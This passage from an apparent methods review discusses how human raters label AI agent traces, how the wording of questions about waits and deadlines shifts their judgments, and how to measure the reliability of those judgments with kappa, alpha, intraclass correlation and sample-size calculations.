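People may agree more about facts than about judgment calls. The cause of a failure can usually be found in the log, whereas the right moment to interrupt depends on how much wasted effort a person will tolerate. *TrajAudit* and Modgil support this view, since both used programming runs of about the same length, but agreement was 0.78 in one and 0.05 in the other.

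But those studies differ in other ways. *TrajAudit*'s raters chose one step and knew that the run had failed. Modgil's could flag as many steps as they liked, and the agent eventually fixed the bug, so they had no failure to trace back from. The smaller study by Qi and colleagues suggests that the number of marks affects agreement. Its question was factual and raters had to cite explicit evidence for every error, yet kappa was only 0.54. It fell to 0.38 when the same students judged whether each error was later repaired, persisted or did no harm. A coefficient for yes-or-no answers at every step is not strictly comparable with one for a single choice, but a factual question is clearly not enough to ensure high agreement.

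Length probably matters too, but no study isolates it. Qi and colleagues used the same pool of raters and the same procedure for both sets of runs, and agreement was much lower on the longer set. But the longer runs also involved programming, where one wrong decision can affect many files and it may be hard to trace a failed test to its cause. Zhang and colleagues have the data for a better test, since their runs range from 10 to 728 steps, but they report how the accuracy of automatic methods changes with length, not how agreement between people does. Length cannot explain Modgil's result, because *TrajAudit*'s raters agreed well on traces of similar length.

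Suggested labels could raise agreement through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Three raters who see the same suggestion may all accept it only because they saw it. Qi and colleagues found that individual models' suggestions matched the final human label 31% to 56% of the time on the programming runs and 53% to 77% of the time on the customer-service runs. They note that no single model determined the labels, but raters may still have anchored on the three suggestions as a group, choosing among them without searching for a fourth possibility.

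In the same data, GPT-5.4 matched the final label on 56% of programming runs when it had the failure details and wrote suggestions for the raters, but on only 10% when it worked from the failed run without those details. The details must have made the model more accurate, and the raters may also have followed its suggestions. The data cannot show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, a team could give every rater the failure details and hide the suggestions from a random half.

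The strongest evidence that anchoring is a real danger comes from *Event-STVG*, where football reviewers often left the interval they were shown unchanged. But anchoring is unlikely to explain most of the gap between Qi and colleagues' two sets, because raters had suggestions in both.

It is also uncertain whether a more detailed rubric helps. Zhang and colleagues had careful rules, such as treating a faulty instruction as the root cause when another agent faithfully carries it out, but their students matched on only 40% of pairs. The students had matched on 25% in an earlier practice round on 100 other runs, under the same definition and rules. They may have improved through practice and better ways of searching the log, or the later runs may have been easier.

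A rubric has to specify which step raters should mark. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, where the run first went off course in a way that led to it, from the decisive step, where a correction would have prevented it. These steps can be far apart, and a rater told only to mark "where it went wrong" could choose either. Precise definitions made video annotators more consistent, but nobody seems to have tested this on agent traces by giving different rubrics to comparable raters who read the same runs.

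*Seeing the Whole Elephant* and *LongRCA Bench* both found that people agree more on which agent was responsible than on which step, even when the same raters judged the same runs. In long traces, many disagreements concern the whole explanation, so allowing a margin of a few steps will not remove them. Modgil's study found very low agreement on interruptions, but it used only one trace, so it cannot show that agreement is usually that low.

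### What a log without clock times hides

All these methods have raters mark a recorded step. This suits run X, where the fault is the deletion. In run Z, the fault is that the agent did nothing for 40 minutes. A rater could mark the end of the backup, when the wait began, or the request for approval, which came too late. Both choices are reasonable, so two raters who agree completely about the delay may appear to disagree if they mark different steps.

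Without clock times, the logs of runs W, Y, Z, S and U would be identical, because each lists the same five events in the same order. Only X, V and T would look different. A study using such logs could test judgments about order but not about deadlines or delays.

Step counts are a poor substitute for time. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, the agent tried to type a command that never reached the terminal. It concluded that the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row while the screen showed an idle prompt. Those 96 steps might have taken two minutes or several hours. A single wait of the same total length would count as one step.

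Even the order of entries can mislead raters. Steps 73 to 77 of the travel run came from one output, so the agent did not necessarily decide on them one after another. If two tools run at the same time, the software may list them by when they started, finished or reached the log. A rater who has to decide whether approval came before deletion needs to know when the approval reached the agent and when the deletion began, so one time per entry may not be enough.

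### A practical protocol

The first task is to turn the log into a list of steps that people can mark. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does much of this. The tool reads six common trace formats and shows each run as nested steps, so work one agent hands to another appears under the step that started it. Users write their own questions and can restrict a question to certain kinds of step or make it depend on an earlier answer. The tool also compares two sets of answers and lists the steps where they differ.

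Huang and colleagues describe steps that each have an actor, a kind and a level of nesting, but they do not mention start and end times. A team that studies timing should check that the conversion keeps these times. It should also give each long gap its own row so that raters can mark it like any other. Part of run Z would look like this.

| Row | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:52 | Backup finishes |
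| 2 | 15:52 to 16:32 | No recorded action for 40 minutes |
| 3 | 16:32 | Agent asks for approval |
| 4 | 16:40 | Manager approves |

The team should use one fixed rule across all runs for adding rows that mark time gaps, such as a row for every gap over two minutes. If only suspicious gaps get a row, annotators can infer the expected answer from the display. Calls that the agent issued together should share a row or a label.

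The next step is to ask the two kinds of question separately. Raters first read the log in order, with the ending hidden, and mark the earliest and latest acceptable moments for the agent to act or for someone to step in. They can then see the outcome and the failure details, and trace backwards to the cause as Li and colleagues' raters did.

To mark the cause of a failure, raters can follow *Fine-MFA* (2026), in which two people independently marked an interval instead of a single step, cited the records that supported it and described how the error spread to later steps. These explanations help show whether raters whose marks are far apart disagree about what caused the failure or read the instructions differently. Raters also need a "nothing went wrong" option, and the set should include some successful runs to check that they use it when it fits.

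Every rater should practise on a few traces that the study will not use. A rater who flags 53 of 56 steps has misunderstood the task, and it is much better to discover this during practice than after the real labelling. The team should decide in advance when it will discard a rater's answers, because a rule written afterwards can easily favour the result the team hoped for.

Annotrace can have a language model answer the questions before the person does. This saves work but can anchor the rater's judgment, so in a study of human judgment the model's answers should stay hidden until the rater has answered independently. The rater may then revise that answer, and the team should keep both versions. The tool records whether a person or a model produced each answer, but that alone does not show whether a person's answer was independent. Neutral summaries like those in *LongRCA Bench* are a safer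 aid, though even they can draw attention to some steps by leaving others out. Huang and colleagues report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 between two models on 22 answers, but these figures do not measure agreement among human raters.

After answering independently, raters can discuss their differences and settle on a final label. The team should calculate agreement from the answers given before that discussion and include every trace, even those on which nobody matched. It should also report how far apart the marks were, in steps and in minutes. At 35 minutes per reading, 60 traces with three raters each would take 105 hours. Marking acceptable windows would take more time, so a small project may do better to cut traces than to cut raters per trace.

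## Wording the question about time

Even when raters can see exactly how long an agent waited, there are many ways to ask them about the wait, such as which of two runs was better, how good one run was, or how long a wait would have been acceptable. People often give conflicting answers when researchers ask them similar questions about meals, money and unpleasant tasks, even though the questions seem to call for the same opinion.

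### When a sequence is not the sum of its parts

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. The standard economic model, which Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, review, adds up the discounted outcomes:

V = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

Here V is the value of the whole sequence; u₀, u₁ and u₂ are the values of the outcomes in successive periods; and δ is the discount factor, the weight of each period relative to the one before. If δ is 0.9, a dinner worth 10 points now is worth 9 one period later and 8.1 two periods later.

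If δ is below 1, people should always want the best outcome first. The model also assumes independence, meaning an outcome adds the same value whatever else is in the sequence. For an agent, a 40-minute wait would then lower a run's value by the same amount regardless of what comes before and after it.

In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) found that people violate both predictions. They asked 95 students about a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant. Of the 82 who preferred it to a local Greek one, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. But when the choice also included a Greek dinner in the other month, 57% put the French dinner second. The first answer requires δ to be below 1 and the second requires it to be above 1. The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner, and since most people eat at home on most nights anyway,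 just mentioning the other evening was enough to change the answer.

The events also have to be close together. Forty-eight museum visitors were asked to schedule one weekend with an unpleasant aunt and one with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first, but only 52% did when the weekends were half a year apart.

Under independence, a dinner that appears in two plans cannot affect the choice between them. Loewenstein and Prelec tested this by asking 51 visitors to choose between plans for five Saturday dinners. When each plan had one French dinner and the rest at home, 88% preferred to have the French dinner on the third Saturday rather than the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, the visitors split almost evenly.

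They proposed a model in which people like sequences that improve but also like good things to be spread out:

V = Σu + βΣd + σΣ|d|.

For each period, d is the value that would have arrived by then if the total were spread evenly, minus the value that has actually arrived. It is positive when more than an even share of the good things is still to come. A positive β means the person likes improvement, and a negative σ means they dislike uneven sequences. The table applies the model to a shorter version with three weekends, in which dinner at home is worth 0, French 1 and lobster 2. The values β = 0.2 and σ = −0.5 are only for illustration.

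| Plan | Σd | Σ\|d\| | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | −1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Home, French, home | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| French, home, lobster | 1 | 1 | 2.70 |
| Home, French, lobster | 2 | 2 | 2.40 |

The person prefers to wait for the French dinner when it is the only treat, but to have it right away when lobster follows.

These were small groups making hypothetical choices, and the pattern is more settled than its explanation. In *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016) argue from four experiments with sequences of payments that people instead weigh the total against how long it takes to build up. The pattern is also distinct from the peak-end rule, which concerns how people remember an experience, because Loewenstein and Prelec's participants could see the whole plan when they chose.

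### Choosing, pricing and allocating

By the late 1990s, many researchers had concluded that people prefer sequences that improve over time. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, suspected that this finding was partly due to the method. Nearly every study had asked people to choose between or rate sequences with different trends, which draws attention to the trend. Frederick and Loewenstein therefore asked some people to choose and others to name a price.

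| Events | When people chose | When people priced |
|---|---|---|
| A fancy French dinner and a modest Greek one, a month apart | 51% preferred the Greek dinner first | 37% would pay more for the Greek dinner first |
| Three tasks on consecutive days, from painful to boring | 73% chose the worst first | Both orders had about the same price |
| Eating three ounces of ketchup today, tomorrow or in three months | 81% chose today | 14% asked for less money to do it today |

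The painful task was an electric shock followed by a blood sample, and the boring one was counting how often "the" appeared in some paragraphs. In a follow-up, 150 students said how much they would want to be paid for each order, and 65% asked for the same amount for both. The dinner result is modest, but the ketchup result is hard to dismiss, because most of those whose price depended on the date wanted more money to eat the ketchup today, the day most people in the other group chose.

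Frederick and Loewenstein's explanation is that each question brings different motives to mind. Someone who chooses a date for an unpleasant task thinks about dreading it and wants to get it over with. Someone who names a price thinks about the task as they would a debt, which is better postponed.

Allocation tasks produced another pattern. In one study, 100 people chose how to distribute 30 movies, massages or severe headaches over eight years. In another, 90 students chose how to distribute 20 headaches, massages or sushi dinners over five years. About half of the sequences were flat or nearly so, and the rest were evenly divided between improving and declining. The most common answer in the eight-year study was four a year for seven years and two in the last, probably because people were trying to divide 30 equally. Many raters asked to distribute 40 minutes of unavoidable waiting across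 a run might spread it evenly for the same reason, even if one long wait would bother them less than several interruptions.

People's allocations of massages were also almost uncorrelated with their allocations of headaches (0.03 and 0.05), so a single discount factor per person is unlikely to determine both.

The conflict between choosing and pricing nearly disappeared when the same people answered both questions. Of 140 students asked about the two dinners, 131 gave matching answers, and about two-thirds favoured having the French dinner first. But the order of the questions still mattered. When the pricing question came first, 76% said they would pay more for French first, compared with 56% when the preference question came first. People seem to have partly adjusted their second answer to match their first, so a rater's matching answers do not show that the wording had no effect.

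Frederick and colleagues argue that many such patterns in people's answers are not mistakes. In one study they describe, people preferred a rising salary to a falling one with the same total, even after learning that saving and investing the falling salary would let them spend more every year. If raters also stand by conflicting answers, no wording will uncover a single true opinion, and the project team has to decide which judgment it needs.

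### Small changes with large effects

Another choice is whether raters see the runs together. In joint evaluation, people see the options side by side, and in separate evaluation, they see only one. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a study in which people set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a particular language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both offered the more experienced programmer more, $33,200 against $31,200. People who saw only the more experienced programmer offered $26,800, while those who saw only the other offered $32,700.

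Hsee and colleagues note that a grade of 4.9 is easy to judge alone, but that it is hard to know whether 10 programs are many or few without a comparison. A 40-minute wait is also hard to judge alone, because a rater who sees only run Z may not know how quickly such requests normally go out. A missed deadline is easier to judge. Hsee and colleagues expect people who know only one reference point to call values on one side of it good and values on the other side bad, with little distinction within each side. Raters who see one run each may therefore object more to run Y missing its deadline by six minutes than to the 40-minute wait in run Z. TicToc's raters saw all three gaps together, which probably made elapsed time matter more to them.

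The starting point for the comparison also matters. Frederick and colleagues describe a study in which people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it now, while people who expected it now wanted $126 to wait a year. Scholten and Read, in *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, call this asymmetry robust and note that it reverses when people make a payment instead of receiving one. People may therefore give one answer about how much worse run Z is for waiting 38 minutes longer and a different one about how much better run W is for asking 38 minutes sooner.

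Weber, Johnson and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, traced the effect to the order in which reasons come to mind. People who could delay a gift certificate thought first of reasons to have it now. They valued a dollar due in a year at 34 cents, while people who could bring a later certificate forward valued it at 57 cents. In a second experiment, Weber and colleagues had people list reasons for both options before choosing. The gap remained when people listed the reasons in their natural order, but was no longer significant when they listed them in the opposite order. A form that asks raters for reasons before they answer should therefore vary whether they first list reasons to excuse the wait or reasons to criticise it.

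A date and a delay can describe the same wait. In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* (Read, Frederick and colleagues, 2005), students chose between a smaller sum of money and a larger, later one. They chose the later sum 59% of the time when the form gave calendar dates, 27% when it gave the delay in months, and 19% when it gave the delay in weeks. A similar gap between dates and delays appeared in an experiment that paid two participants according to their choices. When the form gave both the date and the delay, people chose much as they did when they saw only the delay.

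Part of the reason may be that a period seems shorter when people see only its end date. In *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, Bröder and Krauß (2026) asked people, with no money involved, whether a date or a number of days marked the shorter period. Periods given as dates seemed about 17% shorter in one study and 7% in another. The 7% is more reliable because that study used a wider range of comparisons and checked that people were not simply picking the date. On a 40-minute wait, 7% would be about three minutes, but clock times within an afternoon may not work like dates months away. Even so, this is another reason to print the length of a wait beside the clock times.

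Finally, people discount more over a period when a question divides it into parts. *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) calls this subadditive discounting. According to Frederick and colleagues, Read measured discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month periods within it, and found more discounting over the three parts combined than over the whole. For example, if each part reduced the value of a payment by 15%, all three would reduce it by 39%, but people might take off only 30% for the undivided 24 months. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, found the same effect when people filled in an amount instead of choosing.

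If the effect carries over to agents, the penalties raters give to four ten-minute waits will add up to more than the penalty other raters give to one 40-minute wait. A log could create this difference by accident, because an agent that checks its inbox every ten minutes splits a 40-minute wait into four rows. The form should therefore ask about the total wait.

### From one's own dinners to an agent's work

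Most of these studies asked people about their own pleasures, pains and pay, whereas a rater does not experience the agent's wait. Dread of an unpleasant task explains why someone would eat ketchup today, but it gives a rater no obvious reason to prefer run W.

Studies of lives saved or lost are a closer match, because the outcomes happen to other people. In *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020) had 101 students rate three ways of distributing 24 or 600 lives over three years: all in the first year, all in the last, or equally across the three. In each of eight scenarios, between 55% and 62% rated the equal distribution best. Only two students followed standard discounting throughout.

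*Consistency Among Elicitation Techniques for Intertemporal Choice* (Guyse and Simon, 2011) reports a different result for money. When 78 students ranked sequences of payments, they most often put first the sequence that discounting predicts, such as receiving all the money at once. The two studies also differed in their response scales and number of options, so the type of outcome may not explain the whole contrast. Still, a preference for even spreading in one domain is weak evidence for the same preference in another. An equal distribution of lives may seem to treat people in different years fairly, but the waits in an agent's run don't raise that issue.

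The effect of the question itself seems more likely to transfer. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, surveyed 401 people about saving lives now or in future generations and found that their apparent preference could change dramatically with the question, even though they had no personal stake. Guyse and Simon report that, among the seven methods Frederick compared, respondents discounted future lives less when filling in an equivalent number of lives than when choosing between two programmes. Respondents asked for a preferred sequence even preferred to save more lives later.

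Work by David Fang and Sam Maglio is closest to the rater's task. The University of Toronto's *Missing a deadline has a bigger impact than you might think* describes 18 experiments and studies in which people rated flyers, business proposals, news articles and other work. Everyone saw the same item, but those told it was late rated its quality lower. Fang (2022) reports that early work was rated no higher than work that was just on time, and that being even one hour late could lower the rating. The effect depended on how important the deadline seemed.

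A rater who learns that run Y's notice went out at 17:06 might therefore think it less well written than the identical notice in run W. However, Fang and Maglio's participants were judging human workers. According to Slashdot's *Missed Deadlines Lead People To Judge Work More Harshly, Study Says*, they also thought a late worker had less integrity. People may not draw that conclusion about software, or they may be even less forgiving of a program that has no obvious excuse.

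None of these experiments used agent runs, and most concerned days, months or years. They don't show whether raters would choose W over Z but give both the same score, or whether "asked at 16:32" seems milder than "asked after 40 minutes". A project team could test both cheaply by giving the same pair to several random groups of raters and changing only the question.

### Questions for runs W and Z

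These two runs differ only in when the backup finishes, which is 16:30 in W and 15:52 in Z. A form could truthfully describe Z as the run that finished its backup 38 minutes earlier or as the run that did nothing for 40 minutes after the backup. Raters might well prefer Z after reading the first description. A more neutral form lists all the times and uses the same wording for each run's wait: "Time from end of backup to request for approval: 2 minutes in W, 40 minutes in Z."

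| Format | Possible question | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which agent handled the wait better? | The direction of the preference |
| Separate rating | How good was this agent's timing, from 0 to 10? | Whether the wait bothers someone who sees no alternative |
| Matching | How long a wait would be as bad as this error? | How raters trade delay against another fault |
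| Window | How soon, and how late, may the agent ask after the backup finishes? | The earliest and latest times they accept |

A forced choice is quick, and raters do not have to agree on what a score of 7 means. But if 90% of raters choose W, that shows only that the preference is common, and each of them may consider the difference trivial. In Frederick and Loewenstein's study, 73% preferred to do the worst task first, yet the price was about the same for both orders. Without a "no difference" option, even raters who do not care about the wait must choose.

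Rating each run separately suits a product whose users will see only one run. Different people should rate W and Z, since anyone who rates both will compare them. A sentence such as "agents usually ask within five minutes" makes 40 minutes easier to judge, but raters may then treat five minutes as the limit. Raters can score the content from a log without clock times, then see the times and score the timing, so that lateness doesn't affect their opinion of the work.

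For the matching question, the form could show a version of W in which the staff notice leaves out one department. The rater then fills in how long the agent in Z would have to wait for the delay to be as bad as the omission. If the answer is 25 minutes, the actual wait of 40 minutes is worse than the omission, and if it is two hours, the omission is worse. The form should explain that the notice still goes out at 16:50, so that a longer wait does not also mean a missed deadline. It also needs a box for "no wait would be as bad", because some raters will refuse to make the trade-off.

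The result can depend on which blank the rater fills in. Read and colleagues had 160 people make two delayed payments equally attractive by supplying a missing date or amount. Among those who saw dates, 33% of answers implied a preference for the larger, later payment when the later date was missing, compared with 59% when the smaller amount was missing. The project should therefore ask some raters the reverse question: how many departments would the agent have to leave out for the omission to be as bad as a 40-minute wait? If the two versions imply different trade-offs, the project should report both.

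The window question leads most directly to a written limit. Raters should answer it before they see either run, because the waits of 2 and 40 minutes may influence what they consider normal. The range on the form can also influence their answers. Loewenstein and Prelec asked people when they would use two free dinner coupons. The median delay before the second dinner was 8 weeks with no time limit and 26 weeks with a two-year limit, although people without a limit could have waited just as long. A slider that runs to four hours might produce later limits than one that runs to one hour, so an empty box is safer. Raters should give the limit in minutes after the backup, because a 15-minute limit means 16:45 in run W but 16:07 in run Z.

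The question should resemble the behaviour it is supposed to predict, which is sensible advice that Guyse and Simon repeat from an earlier comparison of methods. If a manager will choose between two agents after watching both, a forced choice is the natural question. A company that needs a rule for when an agent must ask should use the window.

Using two question formats is worthwhile when one can't provide everything a project needs. A team that wants to train an agent to balance speed against accuracy can use forced choices for most pairs and matching questions for a smaller sample, to learn how much the delays matter. A team that uses raters' answers to set a time limit can check it with separate ratings of runs shorter and longer than the limit. If raters set the limit at 15 minutes but score a 20-minute wait as highly as a 10-minute one, they may not care much about the limit they chose.

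Different people should normally answer the two formats, because Frederick and Loewenstein's participants so readily made their answers match. If there are too few raters for that, the team can randomise the order of the formats and compare only the first answers. It can then show raters any conflict between their own answers and ask them to explain it. Someone who chose W but gave both runs 8 out of 10 might say that the agent in Z should have asked sooner, but that the wait did no harm because the notice was still on time.

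## Testing whether the judgments are reliable

Before training an agent on raters' answers or using them to set a time limit, researchers should find out how much those answers depend on who gave them and when. Most of the checks need only arithmetic and a few extra questions.

### Agreement on rare events

Two of Modgil's raters, A and B, flagged 8 and 6 of 56 steps for interruption, with 3 in common.

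| | B flagged | B did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| A did not flag | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Total | 6 | 50 | 56 |

They gave the same answer on 48 steps, a raw agreement of 86%. But 45 of those were steps that neither flagged, and two people who flag few steps will mostly agree by leaving the same ones alone. If A and B had placed their flags at random, the chance of agreement on any step would have been

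(8/56 × 6/56) + (48/56 × 50/56) = 0.781.

Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.35.

If each rater had flagged half the steps, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same raw agreement of 86% would have given a kappa of 0.71.

Kappa also cannot reach 1 when raters flag different numbers of steps. Here it would have reached only 0.84 even if A had flagged every step that B flagged. It therefore helps to report how many flags matched a flag from the other rater, which here is 6 of 14, or 43%.

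Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and allows for missing answers. It compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Modgil's three raters gave 168 labels, 29 of which were flags. Seventeen steps had one flag and six had two. On each of those 23 steps, two of the three pairs of raters disagreed, so 46 of the 168 pairs disagreed overall and Dₒ is 0.274. Two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 29 × 139 / (168 × 167), or 0.287. Alpha is therefore about 0.05. For ordered scales, alpha can use squared differences, so a disagreement between 0 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between 0 and 1.

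### Averaging several raters

For numerical scores, such as timing from 0 to 10, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation:

r = V(moments) / [V(moments) + V(raters) + V(noise)].

V(moments) is the variance due to real differences between the moments, V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V(noise) is the remaining variance. Statistical software estimates all three from a table with one row per moment and one column per rater. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.663 for a single rater means about a third of the variance came from the raters and noise.

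Averaging the scores of k raters divides that third by k. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r].

With three raters, R is 1.989/2.326, or 0.855. With five, it is 3.315/3.652, or about 0.91. The formula assumes that additional raters resemble the original ones. Zhao and colleagues' raters had designed the study, so five outsiders might not reach 0.91.

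Averaging reduces random error, but the formula also counts differences of taste as error. Suppose five raters give the 40-minute wait in run Z a 9 and five give it a 3. The average is 6, a score no rater gave, and recruiting more people like them only makes the 6 more precise. Even with a single-rater reliability of 0.05, the average of 100 raters would have a reliability of 0.84. A high reliability for the average means that a similar group would produce a similar average, which is useful to know, but the individual raters may still disagree.

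A majority vote can hide disagreement between raters. In a small check reported in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared 150 pairs of answers from two versions of a language model. Two of them favoured the same version, by 77 to 58 and 82 to 51, while the third was almost evenly split, 68 to 70. The majority vote was 76 to 61.

Differences in strictness are easier to deal with. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted for how strict and tolerant each rater was, the scores correlated at 0.993 with the plain averages. All three raters had rated nearly every moment, so a strict rater lowered all the scores alike. If each rater sees different runs, a strict rater will make some runs look worse than others, and the project needs enough runs scored by more than one rater to correct for this.

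### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose a share p of people would choose run W over run Z, and a project wants to distinguish p from an even split. The number of independent comparisons it needs is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. For a 60% preference, the fraction is 1.392/0.1, and squaring it gives about 194 comparisons. Detecting a 70% preference takes 47 comparisons, and detecting a 55% preference takes about 780.

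Ties do not count towards these totals. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information, 18% of the usable judgments were ties. At that rate, getting 194 decided comparisons would take about 237 judgments. The majority vote of 76 to 61 had only 137 decided comparisons, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* describes its check as too small for a firm conclusion.

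The comparisons also have to be independent. Someone who is relaxed about delays will excuse most of them, so ten answers from one person tell us less about people in general than one answer from each of ten people. If each rater gives m answers, and any two answers from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the project should divide its total by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

For 20 raters with 10 answers each and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 200 answers are worth about 71 independent ones. Matching 194 independent answers would take 55 such raters. Asking each rater more questions soon stops helping, because at this ρ even an unlimited number of answers from one person is worth only five independent ones.

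Repeated use of one trace causes a similar problem. If 194 people compare W with Z, their answers show what people think of that pair, but they might answer differently about a 40-minute wait in another task. Zhao and colleagues allowed for this by recalculating their results 5,000 times, each time drawing 31 recording sessions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping every moment from each. Their annotated timing windows had an advantage of 0.075 over a fixed window, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.149. Even with 474 rated moments, the advantage was barely distinguishable from zero. When both raters and traces recur, a project should resample both.

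### Exact matches and tolerance windows

An exact-match score gives no credit for near misses, while a tolerance window counts two marks as matching if they are within k steps of each other. *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting both kinds of score when people mark the earliest turn at which an agent could usefully act.

A wider window also makes chance matches more likely. If two people each mark one of 56 steps at random, the probability of a match is

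[56 × (2k + 1) − k × (k + 1)] / 56².

| Tolerance | Matches by chance |
|---|---|
| Exact | 2% |
| Within 2 steps | 9% |
| Within 5 steps | 19% |
| Within 10 steps | 34% |
| Within 20 steps | 60% |

Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can remove most of the apparent advantage of a wide matching window. If raters match within 10 steps on 40% of traces and exactly on 10%, the corrected scores are 0.09 and 0.08.

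Multiple flags inflate agreement further. With a tolerance of two steps in either direction, each of rater A's 8 flags covers five steps, so together they could cover 40 of the 56 steps. A flag that rater B placed at random would then have a 71% chance of counting as a match.

On short rating scales, too, chance alone can produce high agreement within one grade. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer useful help unasked, people and an automated judge graded responses as pass, partial or fail. They gave the same grade to 29 of 45 items (64%) and were within one grade of each other on 42 (93%). On this scale, two grades are more than one apart only when one is a pass and the other a fail. If both had used the three grades equally often and at random, they would have been within one grade 78% of the time.

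Small changes to a timing criterion can greatly change how many labels pass. Ding and colleagues compared a language model's labels for when an action became possible with the turn at which a customer-service worker took it. The label was no later than the action for 87% of actions, at least one turn earlier for 43%, and at least four turns earlier for 12%.

Researchers should choose the tolerance for counting answers as matching before they see the answers, and base it on the task. Five minutes may be negligible for a reminder about next week's meeting but not for a notice due at 17:00. For timing, the tolerance should be in minutes rather than steps, because two adjacent steps may be 40 minutes apart. It also helps to report the exact-match rate and the chance rate alongside the score that uses the tolerance.

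### Checking raters against themselves

Repeating some pairs shows whether raters agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and chose the same side in 51 (68%). If a rater picks their favoured side with probability p each time, the two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Leaving ties aside, a 68% match rate corresponds to a p of 0.8, so individual answers would be more consistent than the match rate suggests.

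People repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. The project then tested its models only on strong preferences, because the slight ones seemed too inconsistent. But with 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, the gap could easily be due to chance. A timing project that excluded slight preferences would also lose judgments about small delays, where it most needs to know whether people care.

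Swapping the left and right options reveals any bias towards one side. If 70% of raters choose W when it is on the left and 58% when it is on the right, the preference for W is 64% and being on the left adds about 6 points. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* showed its automated judges each pair both ways and counted conflicting answers as a tie. That is a reasonable way to score a single pair, but the project should still report how often answers conflict, because a judge who always picks the left would appear to have no preference.

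Identical pairs provide a baseline by showing how often raters report a difference when there is none. If 20 of 100 raters report a difference between two copies of W, and 24 of another 100 report one between W and V, which differ only in a harmless change of order, there is little sign that the change mattered to anyone.

Raters should also give similar answers when only the wording changes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing human ratings for cases where they didn't. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 for harmfulness and a differently worded one 0. Among requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

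Finally, a project can check that answers never move backwards as a delay grows, as Cheng and colleagues did. Their four possible answers and three gaps allow 64 patterns, only 20 of which pass, so someone who answered at random would fail on about 14 of a survey's 20 conversations. But someone who chose "answer directly" every time without reading would pass on all 20 conversations.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks also miss raters who consistently misunderstand the question. A rater who thinks "delay" means the length of the whole run will give the same wrong answers every time. The easiest way to find them is to ask a few raters to explain what they judged.

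### Discarding raters without fixing the result

Psychologists who study how people value delayed rewards have long used trend checks to exclude participants. They typically ask how much money now would be as good as a larger sum after each of several delays. A common rule excludes anyone whose answer rises by more than 20% of the larger sum from one delay to the next, or whose last answer isn't lower than the first by at least 10% of that sum. Under this rule, *A fragile effect* excluded 13 participants (18%), which it calls typical for students.

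Requiring the last answer to be lower removes people who do not mind waiting. *Impulsive people have a compulsion for immediate gratification* states that its version of the rule assumes delay reduces the value of a reward. In *Impulsivity and pain attentional bias in veterans*, the rule removed 24 patients with chronic pain and 6 people in the comparison group, including anyone who did not discount delayed rewards. The remaining patients discounted more steeply than the comparison group, and the uneven removals may have contributed to that difference.

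Suppose 100 raters score agent runs with increasingly long waits. Sixty lower their scores as the wait grows, 30 give every run the same score, and 10 answer at random. A rule that excludes raters whose scores don't fall will remove the 30 and most of the 10. Nearly everyone left will dislike longer waits, so the project may report near-unanimity when only 60% of the original raters held that view.

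Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the average. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' datasets, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. But the filter may also favour extreme raters, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

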